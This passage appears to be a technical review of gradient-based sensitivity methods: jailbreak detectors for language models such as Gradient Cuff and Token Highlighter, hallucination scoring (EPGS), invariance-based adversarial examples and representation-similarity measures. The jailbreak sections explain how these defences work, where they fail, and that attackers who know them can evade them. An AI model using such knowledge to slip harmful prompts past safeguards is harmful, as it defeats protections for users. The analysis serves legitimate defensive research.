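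The shifts are also large. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* compares noise with the size of the token embeddings in Llama-2-7B, and its figures imply that a shift with μ = 0.02 is about 1.7 times as long as a typical embedding. Gradient Cuff therefore tests whether a disguise still works under heavy random noise, which is a kind of average-case sensitivity.

Some of the signal comes from chance variation in f, which is estimated from only ten samples each time. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p and the shifts have no effect, the average of r² is still 2p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.2, this makes r about 0.18 and the norm about 180. The threshold on Vicuna was 131, so a prompt that Vicuna refuses one time in five would typically fail the second step even if its refusal loss were flat. This may make the detector more useful, since a model rarely refuses a benign prompt even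 once, but it also means that a high norm does not prove that the loss is steep.

The comparison with the first step alone does not show how much the shifts contribute, because removing the second step also removes 100 of the 110 samples. A fairer comparison would be to sample 110 answers to the unshifted prompt and set the refusal cut-off to give the same false-alarm rate.

### An independent comparison

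*SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of defences, tested Gradient Cuff on the newer Llama-3-8B against nine kinds of attack, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attacks' average success rate was 23.7% without a defence and 14.8% with Gradient Cuff. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons about whether a prompt is harmful before it reaches the chat model, achieved the lowest rate, 13.5%. GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with respect to the model's weights to those of known harmful prompts, only reduced the rate to 22.4%.

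Gradient Cuff was the most effective defence against one method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. It lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to 64%, while no other defence brought it below 85%. However, it rejected 8.3% of the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, which was more than any other defence, and it caused one of the two longest delays. Gradient Cuff still helped with a newer model and a stricter judge, but less than in the original tests and with more false alarms.

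### Finding the influential words

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) replaces the refusal loss with one that has an ordinary gradient. It fixes a sentence of agreement y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and computes the affirmation loss

−log P(y | x),

which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer to prompt x with that sentence. Like the bound for reworded prompts, this approach uses the gradient of a log probability, but it takes the gradient at each token embedding xᵢ separately:

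Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ.

One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all tokens. The method then picks the quarter of tokens with the highest scores, multiplies their embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1, and lets the model answer the altered prompt. It applies no threshold and does not classify prompts as harmful or benign, so it alters benign prompts in the same way.

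On Vicuna-7B, with β = 0.3, the average success rate of six kinds of harmful prompt fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, while Gradient Cuff lowered it to 24.3%. A trained classifier judged the answers. Shrinking the same number of randomly chosen tokens was less effective, so the gradient helps find the tokens that matter.

The norm is still an imperfect guide to how shrinking an embedding changes the log probability. Multiplying xᵢ by β moves it by (β − 1)xᵢ, so to first order the log probability changes by (β − 1)xᵢ·∇. Only the part of the gradient along the embedding contributes. If the embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 5), the influence is 5, but shrinking the embedding has no first-order effect. If the gradient is (2, 0), the influence is only 2, but shrinking the embedding to 0.3 of its length lowers the log probability by 1.4 to first order.

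The scores rank the tokens within one prompt, so a high score does not mean that the prompt is harmful. In harmless prompts, the highest-scoring tokens were often question words and punctuation marks, such as "How" and "?". The method therefore depends on shrinking being nearly harmless for ordinary requests, which is true only up to a point. Hu and colleagues combined the method with an instruction reminding Vicuna to answer responsibly, and varied β. The last column gives how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older model.

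| β | Harmful prompts that succeeded (%) | Ordinary answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 42.7 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| 0.4 | 24.8 | 59.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 53.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 32.8 |

Almost all the protection came with a clear loss of quality. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* uses the method for a less demanding purpose, showing people which parts of a prompt had the most influence.

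Other papers apply the same score to different problems. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses it to find false answers planted in documents a model retrieves. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) applies it to image tokens to suppress instructions hidden in the image. It also warns that computing the score from only the first token of the answer, which takes less compute, can fail.

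### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Many methods for spotting false answers ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers disagree. They miss errors that the model repeats every time with high probability, which *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* calls stubborn hallucinations. The paper proposes that, when the loss is viewed as a function of the model's weights, well-learned facts sit in flat regions and stubborn errors in sharp ones. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue λ of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights.

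Computing λ for every answer would take too long, so the method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), uses noise instead:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer.
2. EPGS computes the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of the question and computes the gradient again.

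If g is the first gradient and g′ the second, the score is

S = ‖g‖ (1 − cos(g, g′)).

A high score marks the answer as a probable error.

The theory behind the method treats noise in the input as a change in the weights. Suppose the noise moves a hidden state h by Δh, so that a layer with weights W outputs W(h + Δh). Adding WΔh hᵀ/‖h‖² to the weights and leaving h alone produces the same output. At a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, a small change ν in the weights produces a gradient of about Hν, where H is the Hessian. The length of Hν is at most λ‖ν‖, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, so a large gradient under noise is a sign of a sharp minimum.

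The score does not follow from this argument. At an exact minimum, ‖g‖ is zero, so S is zero however sharp the minimum is. The theorem also concerns the length of g′, which does not affect the score. If g is (3, 4) and noise doubles it to (6, 8), the cosine is 1 and S is 0. If noise instead rotates g to (4, −3) without lengthening it, the cosine is 0 and S is 5.

A direct check on 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors in Llama-3-8B supports the link with sharpness. The score had a correlation of 0.855 with λ, and λ was on average 2.5 times larger for the errors. But differences in confidence could produce much of this, because the study did not compare facts and errors of equal confidence. Although all the answers had a probability above 80%, gradients and curvature can still vary widely within that range. For a token with probability q, the gradient with respect to its raw score (logit) has size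 1 − q and the curvature is q(1 − q). As q falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the gradient grows 20-fold and the curvature about 16-fold.

### How well the score finds errors

To isolate stubborn errors, the study sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions with consistent answers. It compared EPGS with six other methods. Four use the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the variety of meanings among repeated answers, and two use the geometry of hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for EPGS and for the best of the six on three sets of factual questions.

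| Model | Questions | EPGS | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS scored highest in every row, but its lead was large only on SQuAD. No other method was consistently second, so a user would have to know in advance which alternative to choose. At these scores, EPGS could help decide which answers to check, but it would make many mistakes as an automatic filter.

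The comparison also depends on how the study decided which answers were wrong. The main results, including those in the table, use a program that measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. With this labelling, EPGS was best at detecting errors in general, including on arithmetic problems, in all 12 combinations of model and test set. When the study counted shared words instead, EPGS was best in only 6 of the 12. On SQuAD with Llama-2-7B, this change raised the AUROC of a rival method, semantic entropy, from 0.48 to 0.75, above EPGS at 0.71. The study attributes the difference to the strictness of word matching, but a few of the reference answers are also doubtful. For example, the study counts "GED" (a US high school equivalency certificate) as a stubborn error in answer to a question about a certificate often earned after high school. The reference answer was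 "elementary school education certificate".

The effect of the noise level is the strongest reason to doubt the explanation. At the default setting, the noise was 8 to 47 times as long as the embeddings, depending on the model. With noise this large, the second gradient can hardly describe the loss near the original input. Yet making the noise another ten times stronger raised the AUROC on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B from 0.69 to 0.80. The study states that results vary by less than 2% across noise levels and concludes that sharpness is a large-scale property of the loss. A simpler possibility is that much of the signal comes from ‖g‖, which involves no noise, but the experiments do not test the two factors of the score separately.

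On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, putting an irrelevant sentence about coffee before the question gave an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.763 for adding noise. Changing where the gradient was taken had a much larger effect. At the model's output layer, the AUROC on the same questions fell to 0.585.

Another drawback, which the study acknowledges, is that a rare fact the model memorised from very few examples could look as sharp as an error. EPGS would then tend to flag correct answers about obscure subjects, where users can least easily check them.

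### Cost, access and newer models

All three methods need access to the inside of the model, so only its developer, or someone running an open model, can use them. They differ widely in how much computation they need. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff raised the time per prompt from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, even when it processed the samples in parallel. Token Highlighter adds a single forward and backward pass. On one set of questions with Llama-2-7B, EPGS took 263 seconds, compared with 123 for the output-based methods and 2,847 for those based on hidden states.

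In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise defences that use internal signals because they cause delays, and defences that look for keywords because no keyword list can be complete. They instead ask a model to grade a prompt from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities it assigns to the ten digits. This method needs neither a gradient nor a list of refusal phrases.

The evidence from other models is limited. Gradient Cuff raised refusals from 45% to 79% on Gemma 7B and from 40% to 99% on Qwen2-7B, but Hu and colleagues tried only two kinds of harmful prompt, and most of the gain came from one of them. EPGS was the best method in six of nine tests on Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. None of the studies shows whether either signal works in the much larger models in use in 2026. People who know how such a test works can also get more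 harmful prompts past it.

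## Networks whose stability and robustness disagree

Most sensitivity tests treat a weak response to a perturbation as a good result, which is valid only if the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Some small edits do change the right answer. For example, a few extra pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and if a network still answers 3, a sensitivity test will count the error as stability. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding is the extreme case, but accurate networks make such errors too.

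### Identical scores for different pictures

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) named these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The perturbation changes the true label, as a person would judge it, but not the network's answer, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation does the reverse.

To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first few numbers are the class scores, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another, then ran the network backwards to get the matching picture. With both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the picture looked like the image that supplied the unused numbers but had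 exactly the class scores of the other. A similarity drop measured at the class scores would therefore be zero for two pictures of entirely different things.

Every classifier has to discard information, since ten scores cannot describe a whole picture. Surprisingly, the discarded information determined which object people saw. The network's unusual design doesn't seem to be the cause, because the network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18, and a gradient-based attack made an ordinary ResNet-152 give nearly the same scores to different pictures.

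Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for putting enough information into the scores to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence about the class. A second classifier, trained only on the ignored numbers, was more accurate than the original. They train the network to make this second classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the scores. After this training, changing the ignored numbers altered the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

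They also tested the remedy by adding to each training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. On test images without this pixel, the ordinary invertible network misclassified 57% and the one trained with the remedy misclassified 35%. The remedy helped, but the network still relied heavily on the pixel.

### Edits that people notice and robust networks miss

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for changes no larger than those robust networks are trained to withstand.

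Their program starts with an MNIST digit, such as an 8, and searches the images of other digits for the closest match, trying small rotations and shifts of each. To change as few pixels as possible, one version sorts the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters into the original. Its successful edits changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Another version limits each pixel's change to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale where white is 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

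Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the labels for that digit agreed on a new digit. Of the 100 automatic edits of each kind, 55 succeeded when the program changed few pixels, 21 when the limit was 0.3 and 37 when it was 0.4. Editing by hand raised the success rate at 0.4 to 88%. The table shows how often three networks' labels matched the new human labels on the successful automatic edits.

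| Network | Few pixels changed (%) | Limit of 0.3 (%) | Limit of 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Trained on PGD attacks up to 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The undefended network already missed many of the edits, and the robust networks missed far more. The percentages for the limit of 0.3 come from only about 21 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a series of networks, where those trained on stronger attacks agreed with people less often about the edited digits.

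They also tested a network with a certificate, which proves that for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the network's correct answer. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the edits made by hand, it agreed on 12%. A network that always kept the original label would agree with people equally often, because people changed their answer on 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of those made by hand. The proof is correct, but the original label it guarantees is wrong for the edits where people changed their answer.

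### The trade-off

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no limit can prevent both kinds of error. Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a certain 3 into a 5, while moving the same 3 slightly to the left changes 80 pixels and leaves it a 3. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 after any change of up to 80 pixels will misclassify the 5. If it is stable only under changes of fewer than 20 pixels, it may misclassify the shifted 3.

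Counting pixels does not measure how similar images are in meaning. A better distance would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone with such a distance could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task.

This argument applies only when the limit is large enough for an edit to change the true label. It does not explain why, in the experiments, networks trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were also worse than the undefended network on the edited digits.

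Part of the explanation may be that a network can withstand changes to MNIST digits by relying on features that would be poor guides to handwriting in general. One such feature is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in this data set. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.4 cannot move them across 0.5. A network's reliance on this count will not show up in its accuracy on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues call such properties overly robust features. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

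These results concern the network's final answer, but its internal scores may behave differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and others, who found it hard to give two images of different classes nearly the same scores in a robust network. A robust network could therefore keep the same answer while its scores shift noticeably, so measuring the scores might reveal an edit that doesn't change the answer.

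### From digits to photographs

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried training on both kinds of example. They tested three versions of a convolutional network on MNIST, using 100 of the digits that Tramèr's team had edited by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits (%) | PGD attacks (%) | Hand-edited digits (%) |
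|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| PGD attacks | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both recovered some of the accuracy on edited digits but lowered accuracy under PGD attacks by about ten points. The test included only 100 edited digits, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. The method also needs people to label the edited training images. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's own labels to retrain the standard network, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%.

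Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to reach other image sets once researchers could train strongly robust networks for them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of it on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that classified 74% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 gray levels. In a small study, people scored only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer matched its original label.

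Some of the errors networks make on such a benchmark are therefore flaws in the benchmark, because a network could score 100% only by giving the original label to pictures that people now see as something else. However, the attacks were aimed at a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do.

### Forty-eight small networks

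In these experiments the answers were too stable. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports another kind of disagreement, in which the network that looks most robust by accuracy has the least stable embeddings.

They trained 48 networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Three networks trained on ordinary images, and the other 45 trained on images altered by one of three attacks, at one of five strengths, with three networks for each combination. All the attacks take a single step based on g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

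- The sign attack, also known as FGSM, changes every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- The length attack adds εg/‖g‖₂, a step of length ε along the gradient.
- The peak attack adds εg/‖g‖∞, which scales the gradient so that its largest entry becomes ε.

Ismalej and colleagues call the last two the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks. For each network, they used three measures to compare the 64-unit layer's embeddings of 1,000 test digits before and after each attack.

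Normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed embeddings, divided by the median distance between the clean embeddings of two different images. A value of 0.1 means the attack moves an embedding, on average, by a tenth of the typical distance between the embeddings of two digit images.

Neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed embeddings whose own clean version is among its ten nearest clean embeddings. It equals 1 if every image's embedding stays close to its starting point relative to the clean embeddings of other images.

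Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets of embeddings as a whole. It uses a closeness score k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(clean, clean) + average k(perturbed, perturbed) − 2 × average k(clean, perturbed).

If the two sets occupy the same regions, the averages are equal and the result is 0. Like the Fréchet audio distance, MMD does not depend on which embedding belongs to which input.

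When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network against the attack used in its own training, the peak-trained network lost the least accuracy, but its embeddings were the least stable of the three at the larger attack strengths. Averaged over all three attacks, its normalised displacement was 0.095 at the middle strength and 0.233 at the highest, and its neighbour recovery fell from 0.77 to 0.30. The sign-trained network had the most stable embeddings.

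### Attacks of unequal strength

Much of the disagreement arises because each network was given a different test. At the middle strength, the sign attack and the peak attack both use an ε of 8 gray levels, but the sign attack changes the image more. If the gradient is (4, −1) and ε is 0.1, the sign attack adds (0.1, −0.1), while the peak attack adds (0.1, −0.025). The difference is much greater for an MNIST image, because most of its 784 pixels have gradients far below the largest. The average length of the actual change was 0.67 for the sign attack, 0.38 for the length attack and 0.16 for the peak attack.

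The table gives the loss of accuracy at the middle attack strength, as a fraction of the test images. Within each column, the attack is the same for every network.

| Trained on | Sign attack | Length attack | Peak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.055 |
| Sign attack | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Length attack | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Peak attack | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.044 |

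The peak-trained network lost only 0.044 in accuracy under the peak attack, but the undefended network lost only 0.055. Among the three defended networks, the sign-trained one lost the least accuracy and the peak-trained one lost the most under every attack in the table, including the peak attack. Their displacements follow the same order. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and stability can agree when all the networks face the same attack.

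The peak attack is mostly a weaker version of the length attack, since both move the image along the gradient. The three attacks can be compared more fairly at strengths where their average lengths are similar. These are the second-lowest strength for the sign attack, the middle strength for the length attack and the second-highest for the peak attack, which all give average lengths between 0.32 and 0.38. At these strengths, training on the same attack reduces the loss of accuracy, compared with no defence, by about 36% for the sign attack, 33% for the length attack and 30% for the peak attack, so the three kinds of training are almost equally effective.

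The study gives a reason to report both accuracy and displacement. Under the sign attack at the highest strength, the undefended network lost 0.856 in accuracy, the peak-trained network 0.721 and the sign-trained network 0.326, with displacements of 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206 respectively. Peak training therefore achieved only a quarter of sign training's benefit in accuracy, but over half of its benefit in displacement. Accuracy changes only when an embedding crosses a decision boundary, so a moderate reduction in movement may prevent few errors. Still, the three networks rank in the same order on both measures, and no defended network had a larger displacement than the undefended one in any test.

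### Sixty-four coordinates or three

Ismalej and colleagues took their main measurements after using M-PHATE, a data visualisation method, to reduce each embedding from the 64 numbers the network computes to three coordinates. M-PHATE builds a graph that links nearby points, then places the points to reflect how easily a random walk could get from one to another.

In this study, the graph also links each image to its perturbed copy. The link strength is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ is the average of these distances. A pair at the average distance therefore has a link strength of 0.37, whether the attack moved the embeddings a long way or hardly at all, so the projection may hide some of the differences it is meant to show.

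The appendix also gives results for the original activations. Under the sign attack at the second-highest strength, the undefended network's neighbour recovery was 0.87 with all 64 coordinates but 0.25 after projection to three, so most of the apparent disruption of neighbourhoods came from the projection. The next table gives the squared MMD under the length attack at the highest strength.

| Trained on | 64 coordinates | 3 coordinates |
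|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| Sign attack | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| Length attack | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| Peak attack | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

By this measure, the peak-trained network has the most stable embeddings of the four networks in the original space but the least stable of the three defended networks in the projection. This reversal does not occur under the sign attack, where the peak-trained network also has the highest MMD of the defended networks in the original space. But the claim that its embeddings are less stable on every measure holds only after the projection.

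The networks are also small and modestly accurate. The undefended ones, trained on 1,000 images, classified 89% of clean test digits correctly. The networks' ranking might change under stronger, multi-step attacks, or if the networks were larger and convolutional.

### Centred kernel alignment

The choice of coordinates changed the ranking in this study, and the choice of measure could do the same. Many researchers compare sets of embeddings with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, give its common linear form. Put the embeddings of N inputs into the rows of a matrix R, and a second set for the same inputs into R′. After subtracting the mean of each column,

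CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖_F² / (‖RᵀR‖_F ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F).

For each set of N embeddings, the matrix RRᵀ is an N by N table of the dot products between every pair. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and computes their cosine similarity. CKA equals 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. It can compare two encoders with different numbers of coordinates, or one encoder's embeddings before and after a perturbation.

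CKA's weakness is that the directions with the largest variance dominate the result. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. Deleting the second gives a CKA of 100/√(100² + 1²), or about 0.99995, between the original and modified embeddings. If the deleted coordinate separated cats from dogs, a classifier could no longer tell them apart despite the high CKA.

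The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of embeddings to match the other as closely as possible. In the same example, after scaling both sets to the same total size, it is about 0.01 on a range from 0 to 2, which is still small but about 200 times the change in CKA.

### Checking a measure against changes in function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, propose that a measure of representation similarity should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. To test a measure, they collect many representations and take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they use the measure to compute its distance from the reference, and they also compute the difference in accuracy.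 The measure's score is the rank correlation between the two.

In one experiment, directions were deleted from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. The threshold for each measure was its distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random initial weights. CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the directions had been deleted, when the accuracy of a simple classifier on the embeddings had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes reached it after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

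PWCCA, which averages the correlations that canonical correlation analysis finds between two sets, reached it at about 55%. But it was too sensitive to random differences. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy, though the copies behave similarly. The table gives rank correlations for five tests, the last four of which use accuracy on data unlike the training data.

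| Test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with directions deleted | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT on misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The row on corrupted images is the closest to a robustness test. It covers 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and changes of contrast, and 100 networks that differed only in their random seed. Neither measure came close to predicting which networks would be more accurate on corrupted images. However, Ding and colleagues computed the embeddings from clean images, so a score that measures how far corruption moves the embeddings might still predict this accuracy. Accuracy may also have varied too little among the networks to give a strong correlation.

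### More measures and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures, with six tests, seven data sets and 14 architectures for images, language and graphs. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check whether it can identify a known difference between networks, such as whether they trained on correct or random labels, relied on a planted shortcut or trained on altered copies of the data.

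No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was best for images. It takes each input's nearest neighbours in both sets and divides the number common to both by the number that appear in either. It is related to neighbour recovery, but compares whole neighbourhoods instead of looking for one matching point.

How the embeddings were prepared also affected the results. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both sets of embeddings to the same size. In one test with BERT, the version without scaling scored 0.86 at separating networks by how many of their training labels were random, while the scaled version scored 0.49. The length of the embeddings evidently contained information about the training, and scaling removed it. Scaling would also remove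 this information from a sensitivity test, where it might or might not be relevant.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich checked whether the choice of measure explained an earlier finding that adversarially robust networks have similar representations. They compared robust networks using CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and a measure of topology. On ImageNet, representations became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased, so the finding was not specific to CKA. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of measure, since only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

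As robustness increased, the networks' predicted classes for ordinary images matched less often, even on ImageNet, where their representations were becoming more similar. Similarity on the global measures was slightly higher for images on which two networks disagreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

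### Perturbing the features instead of the input

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure called Shesha that removes part of the embedding instead of changing the input. It splits the embedding's coordinates into two random halves and uses each half to calculate the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that ranking the pairs by distance gives almost the same order with either half.

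Rotating the embeddings shows how Shesha differs from CKA. A rotation leaves all distances and angles between complete embeddings unchanged, so the CKA between the original and rotated sets is exactly 1. But the rotation mixes the coordinates, so each half of them can contain different information afterwards. In one of Raju's examples, a rotation reduced Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero.

By the standard of Ding and colleagues, a measure should often ignore this change, because a linear classifier that uses all the coordinates can compensate for any rotation. The change matters only to someone who uses part of the embedding, for example to save storage. Even then, the score is an imperfect guide. On CIFAR-10, DINOv2 had the lowest Shesha of 36 families of image encoders, but when classifiers were trained on random halves of the coordinates, only three other families showed less variation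 in accuracy.

Raju also tested whether Shesha predicts robustness to corrupted images. For 170 image encoders, Raju compared the Shesha stability score on clean images with the drop in LogME, an estimate of how well a linear classifier would do, when the images were heavily corrupted. After adjusting for performance on clean images, the correlation was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, where encoders with higher stability scores tended to lose slightly more LogME.
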